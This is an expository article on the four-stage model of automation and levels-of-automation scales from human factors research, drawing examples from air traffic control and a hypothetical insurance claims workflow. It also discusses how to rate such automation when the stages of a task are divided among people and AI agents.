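# The four-stage model of automation applied to workflows divided among people and AI systems

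## The four-stage model and the single operator it assumed

The four-stage model of automation describes how people and machines divide a piece of work. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed rating automation separately for four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying that decision out. A stage's level is how far a machine rather than a person performs it. The paper's examples come largely from aviation, but the vocabulary has spread to data-analysis software and to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

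The model is useful because the usual descriptions of automated work are too vague to show an outsider which part of the work a person still does. A company that calls its process "80% automated" may mean that software closes 80% of cases without a person, performs 80% of the steps, or saves 80% of the working hours. "Human in the loop" is even vaguer, since it can describe either a person who reads all the evidence and then decides or one who has ten seconds to stop a decision the software has already made.

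### The ten-level scale

Before 2000 the standard tool was a single scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle, its sensors and its mechanical arms. The operator was one person at a console. In an experimental system from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, watch it work, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

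The report's scale has ten levels. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues restated in 2000, they run as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out every available option.
3. It cuts the options down to a handful.
4. It puts forward a single option.
5. It carries out that option once the person agrees.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then goes ahead.
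7. It acts without waiting and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only when its own programming calls for a report.
10. It decides and acts alone, whatever the person thinks.

Every level of the scale concerns options, approval, execution or reporting. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in what the computer needs from the person before it acts, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person learns afterwards. The scale does not cover a radar that finds aircraft, or software that works out when two of them will come too close. Two systems can therefore both be at level 4 even if the operator gathered and interpreted all the data in one and the computer did so in the other.

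The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report to the US aviation authorities that Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit, had already identified this gap. Its panel judged that the ten levels best fitted the choice of decisions and actions, and that information needed its own scale. The panel also described the levels as qualitative and relative, so level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as level 4.

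The list became famous anyway, and Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Shneiderman (2020) quotes this remark with approval in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The list is still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the ten levels to sort data-analysis programs in which a person and the software take turns at the work. It found examples of only five levels, and found that research had paid less attention to the higher ones, where software selects and executes actions by itself.

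### Four stages in place of one scale

The 1998 panel divided automation into three parts. It kept the ten levels for making decisions and choosing actions, and it classed carrying them out as either manual or automatic. For information, it added a new scale based on six features: filtering data, sending it to the people who need it, combining or converting it, attaching confidence estimates, cross-checking sensors and responding to users' requests. The scale ran from low, for systems with none of these features, to high, for systems with all six.

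Parasuraman and colleagues changed this scheme by separating acquiring information from analysing it and by letting the level of automation vary along a continuum at every stage, including action. Other researchers later developed separate scales for the individual stages.

Parasuraman and colleagues also widened the definition of automation. The National Research Council had defined it as a device or system that does, in part or in full, something a human operator used to do. They added functions that a human operator conceivably could do. Both definitions are relative to a person. Once a machine has taken over a function completely and permanently, people stop thinking of it as automation. Few drivers, for example, regard a car's starter motor as a replacement for someone turning a crank.

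The four stages come from a simple account of how a person processes information. People first take in signals, which includes directing their eyes and attention at the right things. They then become conscious of what they have sensed and work on it in memory, comparing, combining and inferring. They use the results to make a decision, and finally they act on it. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that this was a great simplification, because in most real tasks the stages overlap and an action changes what the person sees next. The National Research Council acknowledged the same about its own split, which it defended as convenient. The stages therefore need to be useful for sorting functions, and the model can still be used if psychologists find that the brain does not keep them separate.

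Air traffic control supplies an example of each stage:

- Information acquisition is sensing and registering data. Radar is an old form of automation here, and a newer display may also highlight the aircraft that need attention first.
- Information analysis combines data or projects them forward. Where two runways converge, a display aid can show how the aircraft approaching one would line up with those approaching the other. Without it, the controller has to make that projection mentally.
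- Decision selection is the choice among courses of action. In the late 1990s the Center-TRACON Automation System, a set of software tools then in field trials, was to offer controllers "resolution advisories", which are proposed ways of keeping two aircraft apart.
- Action implementation is the execution of the choice. Once a controller has decided to pass an aircraft to the controller of the next sector, a single keystroke can complete the transfer.

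Because the levels are independent, a system can score high at one stage and low at the next. A system's automation profile lists its level at each of the four stages. Parasuraman and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems to show the range. System A has moderate to high automation of information acquisition and low automation everywhere else, so a person interprets the information, decides and acts. System B has high automation at all four stages. The profile shows customers that a person makes every decision in System A, a fact they would not learn if an organization truthfully called it "partly automated".

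### A procedure that sets ceilings

The model was meant for designers and includes a procedure for applying it. The designer picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then checks how this profile would affect the person who will work with the system. Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first because automation changes what people do, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine as well as taking work away. If the profile passes, the designer applies secondary tests, mainly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. If it fails, the designer adjusts the levels and starts again.

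Suppose operators in trials do better with a level 4 decision aid than with none, and worse with anything above level 6. The human criteria then leave a range from 4 to 6, and the secondary criteria narrow the choice within it. A reliable aid for a low-stakes, reversible decision might go to level 6, while an unproven aid for a dangerous decision would stay at level 4.

The National Research Council gave several reasons to distrust a precise reliability figure such as 0.997. The estimate is an average with a wide spread around it, and it leaves out events that no analyst thinks of, such as when a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to New York's radar approach facility. Human error rates depend heavily on fatigue, stress and experience. Software has so many possible inputs that testers can try only a fraction of them.

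Even an accurate warning system can be unreliable for its operator. The Council reports a calculation by Parasuraman and others for a system that catches 999 of every 1,000 real hazards and gives a false alarm in 5.9% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, a million situations include 1,000 hazards, which produce 999 true alarms, and 999,000 safe situations, which produce 58,941 false ones. Only about one alarm in 60 is real, and an operator who learns this from experience may start to ignore them all.

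Parasuraman and colleagues treated risk as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. The National Research Council contrasted transferring an aircraft to another controller, which has predictable and fairly harmless consequences, with sending an aircraft an instruction, which the pilot may be unable to follow or may follow wrongly. For riskier tasks, it recommended that automation of decisions go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4). It accepted high levels where uncertainty and risk are low. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adopted the same limit.

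The Council also advised that where the computer has narrowed the choice to a few options or to one, the controller should carry out the decision by hand or by voice. This encourages the controller to look at what the computer has recommended. The advice only makes sense if one rates the stages separately, because it uses a lower level of action automation to check a higher level of decision automation.

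These limits are upper bounds, so a ceiling of level 4 also permits levels 1, 2 and 3. The model gives no reason to automate up to the ceiling for its own sake. Shneiderman, however, sees the four stages as a refinement of the old list that still treats full automation as the goal. That is a fair criticism of how many engineers have used the ten levels, but it is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which harm to the operator's performance is a reason to choose a lower level.

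His other objection is stronger. A single scale from human to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other, but good tools often provide both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs. A high level of automation at some stage therefore does not by itself prove that the person has lost control of the result.

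### What automation can cost the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues' human criteria are workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to what the person can supply. It can be expressed as the time a task requires divided by the time available. Automation is usually meant to lower workload, and often does. In a simulation of Amsterdam airspace, experienced controllers had a lower workload when software detected conflicts for them, and a still lower one when it also proposed solutions. But the FAA's chapter warns against automation that reduces work during cruising flight, when there is already little to do, and adds to it during take-off and landing.

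Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. It tends to decline when a machine makes changes to a system, because people are less aware of changes that others make than of their own. Better displays only partly solve this. The National Research Council concluded that people seem to need to make active choices in order to remember the state of a system.

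Complacency is a lapse in monitoring caused by trusting automation too much. People become less ready to catch a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. The Council cites laboratory work in which people monitoring highly and consistently reliable automation detected its failures less well than people who did the same task by hand, especially when they had other tasks to attend to. It also cites a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after a sensor problem silently disabled its satellite navigation. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not consult the other sources that would have shown its position.

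Skill loss is the decay of an ability through lack of practice. Some lost skills do not matter. For example, controllers who no longer enter data by hand may have become worse at it without any harm to safety. It is more serious if controllers come to rely on software to resolve conflicts and can no longer resolve them unaided, because someone has to do it when the software fails.

These effects bear mainly on failure performance, which is how well people do the task when the automation stops working or is wrong. The National Research Council's panel set out the connection in a simple model. A controller with faded skills and a poor grasp of the traffic needs longer to recover from a failure. Meanwhile automation may let more aircraft into the same airspace, and closer spacing leaves less time for recovery. The margin of safety is

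time available − time needed to recover,

and more automation can shrink it from both ends. The panel called the shape of its recovery curve plausible but hypothetical.

Later evidence also suggests that the losses are not inevitable. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, Wickens described it as conventional wisdom that automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. He reported that his own 2010 study had found cases without this trade-off. He suggested that clear displays may protect the operator, as may training people to expect surprises. The criteria are best read as a list of things to test for.

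### The person who takes over

All of these problems affect one person. The operator who has stopped watching and whose skills have faded must also notice the fault, understand the situation and take the controls. The FAA's chapter explicitly states the premise that automated systems must not remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail.

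A well-known remedy for complacency relies on the same premise. In an experiment described by the National Research Council, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a simulated flight. Midway through the session, the participants did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, their detection of engine faults was about 66% better than before, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. The practice helped because the same people did the task by hand and then monitored the automation. Giving one employee ten minutes of manual work would not help a colleague in another department who monitors the results.

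Recent frameworks have mostly kept the assumption of a single user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces its autonomy levels for AI agents to the 1978 scale and the 2000 model. It grades an agent by its relation to "its human user", who may direct every action, work alongside the agent, advise it or merely approve risky steps. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) criticizes the 2000 model for focusing on what the machine should do, and proposes focusing instead on what the coupling between human and machine should achieve.

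But air traffic control, which supplied many of the 2000 model's examples, always involved more than one person and one machine. The National Research Council counted controllers, their supervisors and pilots as a single team, and noted that traffic managers and airline dispatchers needed much of the same information. It also found that automation could leave some members of the team knowing less. A neighbouring controller is less likely to notice a keyboard entry than a spoken instruction, and the same problem arises when text messages replace radio between controllers and pilots. Someone working remotely can also change a system's settings before the others who depend on it realize.

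The collision-avoidance system in airliners shows how automation can cause problems for someone other than its operator. When two aircraft come too close, the system advises the pilot on a manoeuvre. Sometimes the controller on the ground, who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, did not know what the pilot was about to do. An assessment of only the pilot's workload and awareness would miss this problem.

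The person best placed to take over is also not always free to do so. The Council recounts a subway accident near Washington, D.C., in a heavy snowstorm. Management had allowed train operators to control their speed by hand occasionally, then suddenly withdrew that permission without explanation. One operator, worried about the weather, asked to drive manually, but the central controller had to enforce the new policy and refused. Snow on the tracks kept the automatic speed control from stopping the train, which hit a stationary one. The investigators named both the policy and the refusal as a major factor in the crash.

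## How to tell the stages apart and grade each one

To describe a system's automation profile, an analyst assigns each function to a stage and then gives it a level. Both steps require judgment. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a scheme from Airbus's defence division, observe that even experts struggle to distinguish some categories in earlier frameworks. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, call any division of work into functions somewhat arbitrary. Simple tests still settle most cases, and the difficult ones tend to fall into a few familiar kinds.

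### Selecting data or inferring from it

Software is acquiring information when it collects, sorts, highlights or hides recorded data, and analysing it when it infers something nobody recorded, such as a forecast or a diagnosis. A useful check is whether the output could be false even if every input were correct. Predicted flight arrival times could be, but a list of flights sorted by scheduled arrival time could not.

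A feature's name does not reveal its stage, as priority lists show. Suppose a city keeps a list of restaurants awaiting a hygiene inspection. If the software sorts them by the date of the last inspection, it only orders recorded data. If it sorts them by the predicted chance of a violation, it infers something about each restaurant. If it also moves up restaurants where an outbreak would make more people ill, it is weighing outcomes, which belongs to decision selection. Lee and Seppelt class all prioritizing as acquisition, which fits the list sorted by date much better than the other two.

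The same check works for filters. One that hides messages more than 30 days old selects by a recorded fact, while a spam filter has to infer whether each message is spam. Lee and Seppelt rate filtering as more autonomous than highlighting, because highlighting leaves the underlying data visible and filtering makes people attend to whatever the automation selects as relevant. A filter can also resemble a decision, since nobody will act on an item that nobody sees, but that effect depends on who works with the filtered data later.

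### Inferring something or deciding what to do

Parasuraman and colleagues classify a step as decision selection rather than analysis if it relies on assumptions, stated or unstated, about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Lee and Seppelt use the same test.

Consider a bank whose software gives each card payment a probability of fraud. The probability is an inference. A rule that blocks every payment above a cut-off is a decision, because the evidence about a payment cannot tell the bank where to put the cut-off. Let L be the loss from letting a fraudulent payment through and C the cost of blocking a genuine one. For a payment with fraud probability p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and letting it through has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is cheaper when

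p > C / (C + L).

If a missed fraud costs $400 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $20, the bank should block any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If a wrongly blocked payment costs $100, the cut-off rises to 20%. A bank that picks 80% because it sounds cautious is implicitly treating a wrongly blocked payment as four times as costly as a missed fraud.

The score itself may also contain a value judgement. Developers sometimes train a model to avoid missed frauds more strongly than false alarms, which can push its scores upwards. The output then looks like a plain probability, although it also reflects someone's view of which error is worse.

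The test works less well for alerts. If the cut-off only sends a payment to a human reviewer, someone still had to weigh the reviewer's time against the risk of missing a fraud, so a strict reading makes the alert a decision. But whether to block the payment, the decision that matters most to the customer, is still open. Specialists disagree about how to class alerts. Lee and Seppelt class alerts and warnings as acquisition, because they direct a person's attention. Ruscio and colleagues class them as analysis, as does Save (2014) in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an account of how a European research project classified automation in air traffic management. The analyst can avoid the dispute by stating which choice the rating concerns. In this example, the alert is a decision about which payments a person will review, and analysis for the choice of which payments to block.

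Sources similarly disagree about which stage includes generating options. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003), a NASA paper on crewed spacecraft, puts listing options under analysis and ranking them under decision. Ruscio and colleagues put both under decision, as the ten-level scale did. The costs-and-values test mostly supports the NASA version. Software can list every route an aircraft has the fuel to fly without judging any of them, but it needs criteria for a good route to pick the best three.

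### Choosing and executing

A decision fixes what will happen, and an action makes it happen. The boundary is clear when the level of automation changes for one but not the other. Save's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners. Normally a pilot who receives one of its advisories disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. Save rates the decision stage C4 in both cases, on a scale from C0 to C6, while action implementation rises from D2 to D6, on a scale from D0 to D8. It stays below D8 because the crew still monitors the manoeuvre and can take over.

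An "accept" button is harder to place because one click can both settle a choice and start its execution. If the click only records agreement and a clerk then does the work by hand, it belongs to decision selection and the action is manual. If the click also starts the software, it appears in both columns in GALA, as approval of an option the system preselected (decision, level 2) and as approval of the system's proposal to start (action, level 2). Proud and colleagues list approval only under action. An analyst who reads a GALA profile without knowing this could mistake one click for human involvement at two points.

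A language model's summary can combine several stages. Suppose a model reads 40 pages of correspondence about a late delivery and writes a paragraph ending "we recommend a full refund". It has selected passages, inferred what happened and weighed the outcomes for the customer and the company. Someone can rate these as three functions, but no intermediate output shows where one ended and the next began. Deleting the recommendation might not leave pure analysis, because the model may have chosen and worded the facts to support the refund.

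Grading is also harder when a person and an AI system converse. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which an AI system gives information or a recommendation to a person who decides, from collaboration, in which the two go back and forth and each round builds on the last. A reader who takes the refund summary as it stands is receiving augmentation. If the reader asks the model to check the contract, disputes its reading and requests a new recommendation, the stages recur several times, with the work divided differently between them. A single level per stage for the whole conversation would be at best an average, so it makes more sense to rate each round, or only the round that settled the outcome.

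### Scales for each stage

Once each function has been assigned to a stage, it needs a level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues used the ten-level scale for decision selection but left the number of levels open for the other stages, because the ten levels would need changes to suit other kinds of work and the number of useful levels would differ from stage to stage. Save repeats both reasons.

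Proud and colleagues filled the gap with eight levels for every stage. They were designing flight-management software for a spacecraft and wanted to know how autonomous each of its functions should be. They named the stages observe, orient, decide and act, after a model of decision-making by the military strategist John Boyd. Four of the eight levels show how the scale works:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
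|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person gathers and monitors all data | The person analyses, predicts and interprets | The person ranks the options unaided | Only the person can execute |
| 3 | The computer shows all data, unfiltered | The computer leads on analysis and prediction; the person interprets | Both rank; the person's ranking takes precedence | The computer executes once the person approves |
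| 5 | The computer shows only filtered data, in no order of priority | The computer interprets, with the person as a backup | The computer ranks and shows all its results and reasons | The computer executes unless the person objects in time |
| 8 | The computer shows the person no data | The computer shows no results | The computer shows no ranking | The computer executes and allows no intervention |

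At the lower levels, the scale mostly measures who does the work. From level 6 upwards, the computer works independently, and the levels increasingly measure how much the person can see or override. Scores are not interchangeable between columns. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting.

To choose a level, designers answer a questionnaire about each function. The version for decision functions has 35 questions, such as how well a person could find an alternative after overriding the computer and how much time the function allows. The answers produce two numbers, the highest level that people would trust and the level that cost and benefit would justify, and the designers adopt the lower one. An earlier version merged the two into one score, so designers could not tell whether distrust or expense was preventing a higher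 level. In trials on a planned spacecraft, functions used during ascent scored as more autonomous than those for other phases of flight, and decision functions scored as the least autonomous in each phase. But the team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so a result of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 in the table.

In 2012, Save and Feuerberg instead gave each stage as many levels as it seemed to need. They combined theoretical work with a study of 26 automated functions from aircraft and air traffic control. Their taxonomy has six levels each for acquisition and analysis, seven for decisions and nine for actions. These counts include the manual level, numbered zero, in each stage. The decision levels run from human decision-making (C0) through "automated decision support" (C2) and "rigid automated decision support" (C3) to full automation (C6).

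These scales can record differences that matter to the people who use the tools. Save compares programs that warn air traffic controllers in advance of conflicts between aircraft. Some check for conflicts only when a controller asks, for instance before giving an instruction, and others raise alerts on their own. Both kinds analyse information, but those that raise alerts have a higher level of automation and gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, predictions were less accurate, and the lower level worked better because it produced fewer nuisance alerts.

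GALA returned to using the same number of levels at every stage, from 0 to 5, and gave each level a common meaning across the stages. Level 0 is no support, levels 1 and 2 are support under the operator's control, level 3 is automation the operator supervises, level 4 is automation the operator can only monitor or occasionally check, and level 5 is automation cut off from the operator. For filtering, the level depends mainly on who controls the criteria, so filters that hide the same items can be at different levels. A filter that follows the user's own settings is at level 2. If the system or its designers set the criteria, the filter is at level 3 when the operator can change them, level 4 when the operator can only see them, and level 5 when the operator can do neither.

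The most recent of these scales comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) keeps NASA's eight levels but names them, because a level's meaning can be unclear from its number alone. From 1 to 8, the names are "human", "operated", "informed", "task delegation", "play delegation", "goal delegation", "mission delegation with veto" and "mission delegation". A "play" is a predefined plan, as in team sports. The paper also classes the person as in the loop up to level 4, on the loop from 5 to 7 and out of the loop at 8.

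The names are easier to remember than numbers, but each one covers all four stages, which partly brings back the single scale that the four-stage model replaced. A system that observes at level 6 and acts at level 3 has no name. TNO's own recommended design for supervising uncrewed boats, which the team tried out with naval experts, mixes levels across the stages.

### The same function on different scales

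An arrival manager shows how much the schemes can differ. The software uses flight plans, radar and weather to calculate a landing sequence and a time for each aircraft. It might then advise the controller that a flight should lose two minutes. The controller decides how, for example by slowing the aircraft or lengthening its route, and instructs the pilot by radio.

Ruscio and colleagues rate the tool at 3 for acquisition, 5 for analysis, 2 for decision and 0 for action. Save treats it only as a tool for decision and action selection, and places it considerably lower than the collision-avoidance advisory. Its radio instructions would be at level 1 on the NASA scale, where only the person can execute. But its calculation, which is at the very top of GALA, would score about 6 out of 8 on the NASA scale because the controller sees the results. The analysis scores differ because Ruscio and colleagues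 grade analysis by whether the operator can see and change the criteria, while Proud and colleagues grade it by whether the operator sees the output.

The advice to lose two minutes is harder still to place on the NASA scale. If the controller also works out a sequence and gives it priority over the software's, the function is at level 3 for deciding. If the software does all the ranking and shows a reduced set of choices without its reasons, the function is at level 7. The controller's freedom to ignore the advice does not lower the score, because the scale grades decisions by ranking and display and covers permission to proceed under action. On TNO's version, the calculation would count as "goal delegation" and the radio instruction as "human".

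The schemes also differ in how they classify a time limit for objections. Suppose software will carry out its choice unless a person objects within 30 seconds. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale. Proud and colleagues put it under action, at level 4 for a preset time and level 5 for a time that depends on the situation. Ruscio and colleagues put it under decision, at level 3, and require that the time be adequate. In TNO's scheme, the preset limit is part of "task delegation", where the person is "in the loop". That label overstates the person's role, since the software proceeds even if the person doesn't respond.

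A rating such as "level 5" means very little without the name of the scale, the stage being rated and preferably the scale's description of that level.

### Are discrete levels worth having?

In 2018 Miller objected that even good schemes lose information when they cut a continuum into levels. Save's account of two arrival manager tools illustrates the problem. One gave loose advice, such as a code meaning "lose six minutes or more". The other gave an exact speed and an exact time to begin descending. Both would count as proposing a single option on the ten-level scale, but controllers preferred the loose advice, which left them several ways to reach the same goal. In the airspace where researchers tested the tools, terrain and other constraints often made the exact advice impractical, and a controller who could not follow it had to bypass the tool.

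Save could record this difference by giving the exact version a higher level, so one response to the objection is to add levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to an article in which David Kaber called for finer-grained models, doubt that this would help, because models that predict performance from levels depend on data that researchers largely do not have, and finer levels would require even more. Sheridan was sceptical too, arguing in a commentary quoted in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that design would remain largely a matter of experience and trial and error. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan also said that the levels were never meant to prescribe designs, and cited the US road-safety regulator's categories for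 automated vehicles as levels unsuited to their context.

The main argument for levels is that they help people communicate. Ruscio and colleagues argue that engineers still have to work out what the person and the machine will each do, and that levels give the many professions involved a common vocabulary for doing so. Van Tuijn and colleagues want designers, operators and the people who set norms to share one frame of reference. Planners already use levels this way. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, which coordinates European air traffic research, matches its levels of automation to the European aviation regulator's levels for AI. A continuous description of every system would be more accurate, but it would be hard to write into a rule or a contract.

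This defence is convincing for labels that summarize a description but much weaker for levels used as measurements. It also works only if different people give the same system the same label. Proud and colleagues expected personal bias to affect their questionnaire and suggested averaging the answers of several users with different backgrounds. Ruscio and colleagues were still validating GALA when they published it.

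## What a stage means when different agents do the work

The four-stage model can describe work divided among several operators, as long as the analyst first specifies which piece of work the stages belong to. A hypothetical insurer's claims workflow illustrates why.

A customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen floor. An AI agent emails the customer and the plumber for photographs and invoices, and files what they send. A statistical model estimates the damage at $6,200 and the probability of fraud at 4%. A human claims adjuster reads the file and chooses to pay, refuse or investigate. If the adjuster chooses to pay, a payment system sends the money.

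This is a divided workflow, a sequence of work whose stages different agents perform. An agent is any person or AI system that does part of the work, and it is simplest to count ordinary software such as the payment system as well. Each point where one agent's output becomes another's input is a handoff. The workflow maps onto the four stages like this:

| Stage | Work on the claim | Agent | Level of automation |
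|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Requesting and filing photographs and invoices | AI agent | High |
| Information analysis | Estimating the damage and the probability of fraud | Statistical model | High |
| Decision selection | Choosing to pay, refuse or investigate | Adjuster | Low |
| Action implementation | Sending the money | Payment system | High |

Both estimates count as analysis because neither determines what the insurer should do, and the insurer has no cut-off above which software refuses a claim. The decision level is low because the software neither narrows the adjuster's choices nor recommends one.

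The column of agents is an addition to the original model. Parasuraman and colleagues did not need it, because in their examples the same operator did whatever the machine did not. In a company with 300 employees, a customer who knows only that automation is "low" at the decision stage can't tell who decides.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the claims workflow, each stage has its own agent, so every handoff is a boundary between stages. To look for where an error entered, an investigator can compare what went in and what came out at each of the three handoffs.

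An insurer could also put several agents within one stage. One model might estimate the damage and another the probability of fraud, or an AI agent might collect invoices while a human surveyor photographs the floor. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026), a position paper on software for running business processes, gives the example of technical, legal and business agents that all evaluate the same product at once. Calling the whole acquisition stage "half automated" would mislead if the insurer settled most claims using the surveyor's photographs and the AI agent only collected invoices. It is better to list the functions within the stage and rate each one.

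In a third arrangement, each agent runs all four stages on its own subtask. After a bad storm, one AI agent might arrange repairs while another finds the family somewhere to stay. The accommodation agent looks up vacant rooms, estimates how long the repairs will take, picks a hotel and books it. Dumas and colleagues describe a similar division in travel planning, where a master agent gives hotels, flights and the itinerary to separate sub-agents. No agent corresponds to a single stage, and the claim involves several decisions. Each subtask therefore needs its own profile, because "Decision selection: low" could describe the repairs, if a person approves them, but not the hotel booking.

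The order of the agents does not show which arrangement a workflow has. In one of Dumas and colleagues' examples, four agents write contracts in a fixed sequence. The first selects a template, the second customizes the clauses, the third checks compliance and the fourth assesses risk. The first two mostly make choices and the last two mostly analyse the result, so the agents do not match the four stages one-to-one, though the sequence might suggest that they do.

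### Why a rating must name its reference task

An agent can perform one stage of a larger task while running all four stages of its own task. The statistical model in the claims workflow takes in photographs, infers which floorboards are beyond repair, selects repair or replacement as the basis for the price, and writes a report to the file. Writing the report is the model's action, but the report is incoming information for the adjuster, who still has to make a decision, and analysis for the claim as a whole.

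All of these labels are correct, but mixing them in one profile makes it misleading. The company that sells the model can truthfully advertise that it automates all four stages of estimating damage. If a manager copies the "high" for decisions from that advertisement into the profile of the claim, the profile will wrongly suggest that the insurer lets a machine decide who gets paid. The manager could just as easily make the opposite mistake and write "low" for acquisition because the adjuster reads the file without help, which would leave out the AI agent that assembled the file.

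*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), an MIT report on decisions that people and computers make together, describes the structure behind this problem. It defines a function as what a system does and a process as how the system does it. The steps of a process are themselves functions, so each "how" becomes a "what" one level down. If settling the claim is the "what", estimating the damage is part of the "how". But estimating the damage is the "what" for the engineers who build the model, and reading photographs is part of how the model does it. The hierarchy also extends upwards, since settling one claim is a step in running a claims department.

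The same automation rating can mean different things at different levels of the task hierarchy. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, argues that the four stages are coarse groupings of more specific tasks, and that a level of automation combines how much authority the machine has with how high its task is in the hierarchy. His example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to photograph a target. The operator can order the whole mission, only the flight to the target, or one waypoint at a time. A machine that needs no approval to fly to a single waypoint has the same authority over its task as one that needs no approval for the whole mission, but the second makes far more of the decisions. Miller also includes the resources a machine controls. An assistant who can commit $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over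 $100, even if both are booking the same trip.

A rating therefore has to begin with a reference task, the piece of work whose stages the analyst labels. The choice depends on who will use the rating. A customer cares about settling the claim, so the damage report is analysis. An engineer who wants to improve the model can make estimating the damage the reference task and divide it into four stages. Either choice is sound if the analyst uses the same task in every column.

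"Settling a claim" is still too loose because it does not fix where the work begins and ends. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, defines a task by its objective, constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for valid completion. The completion conditions matter most here. The survey distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that stay open while other people respond or later events occur. If the insurer counts a claim as settled once it sends a refusal, an appeal is a new task. If the claim stays open until the time for appeals has passed, the people who hear appeals belong in the profile. A usable definition would be "settle one home claim, from the customer's first report until the insurer pays or refuses, excluding appeals".

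### Can a profile describe a group?

Naming the reference task makes the labels consistent, but it does not yet justify applying the model to several agents. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The stages are functions, not parts of a mind.
2. Functions can go to any agent able to perform them.
3. So a profile can describe how a group does a task.

Parasuraman and colleagues took their stages from an account of how a person processes information, but they used them to sort what systems do, which supports the first premise. A radar, for example, can register an aircraft without perceiving it as a person does. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, sorted the same kind of work differently, into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Their list has two functions concerned with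 options and only one with information. The two lists can both be useful as ways of sorting functions, although they could not both be correct as accounts of the mind.

Still, a list of functions leaves out how a mind carries information from one stage to the next. An adjuster who estimated the damage personally would remember that the figure rested on one blurred photograph and could allow for this when deciding. When the $6,200 estimate comes from the model instead, the adjuster learns about the photograph only if somebody designed the report to mention it.

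Earlier work supports the second premise well. Endsley and Kaber assigned each of their functions to a person, a computer or both. Miller wrote of a "supervisor" and a "subordinate" and deliberately left open which one was the machine. But the agent must be able to perform the function, which rules out some divisions. Kaliardos and Hansman note that how to allocate a function is a question only where a person and a machine can both perform it. There must also be something to hand over. If a language model read the whole file and returned only the word "refuse", there would be no separate analysis to give to another agent.

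The conclusion follows from these premises if the profile is meant as a description. But a group profile should also state whose position it describes, because every level compares a machine with a person, and a group contains several people. Suppose the payment system sends money as soon as the adjuster approves, and a finance clerk sees the payment in a report the next morning. On the ten-level scale, the system is at level 5 for the adjuster, whose approval it needs, and at level 7 for the clerk, who learns of the payment afterwards.

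The conclusion does not extend to the procedure for choosing levels, because that procedure tests a profile by its effects on the operator and a group has no single operator. For example, automating document collection might save the adjuster an hour a day but give the telephone staff an extra hour of calls from customers who cannot upload a photograph. Kaliardos and Hansman also warn that the best allocation for each part may not be the best for the system.

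### Loops and overlaps

The claims workflow has both the loops and the overlaps that Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged. If the adjuster chooses to investigate, the AI agent asks the plumber for a fuller invoice, the model revises its estimates, and the file returns to the adjuster, so the stages occur twice.

A profile can still describe work that loops back to an earlier stage, since the stages classify functions and need not happen once each in a fixed order. The analyst can rate each pass separately, as with the rounds of a conversation with an AI system, which matters if a human investigator collects the evidence the second time. Dividing the work can also make loops easier to study, because the computer system can log when and why a file goes back from the adjuster to the AI agent. A person who reconsiders a claim alone may leave no record of it.

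A stage is harder to assign when more than one agent does it. An adjuster who distrusts the model's estimate of $6,200 might open the photographs and work out a different figure. The adjuster is then doing analysis, although the table assigns analysis to the model. The profile has to record that they share the stage, or it will describe the insurer's written procedure instead of the work its employees do.

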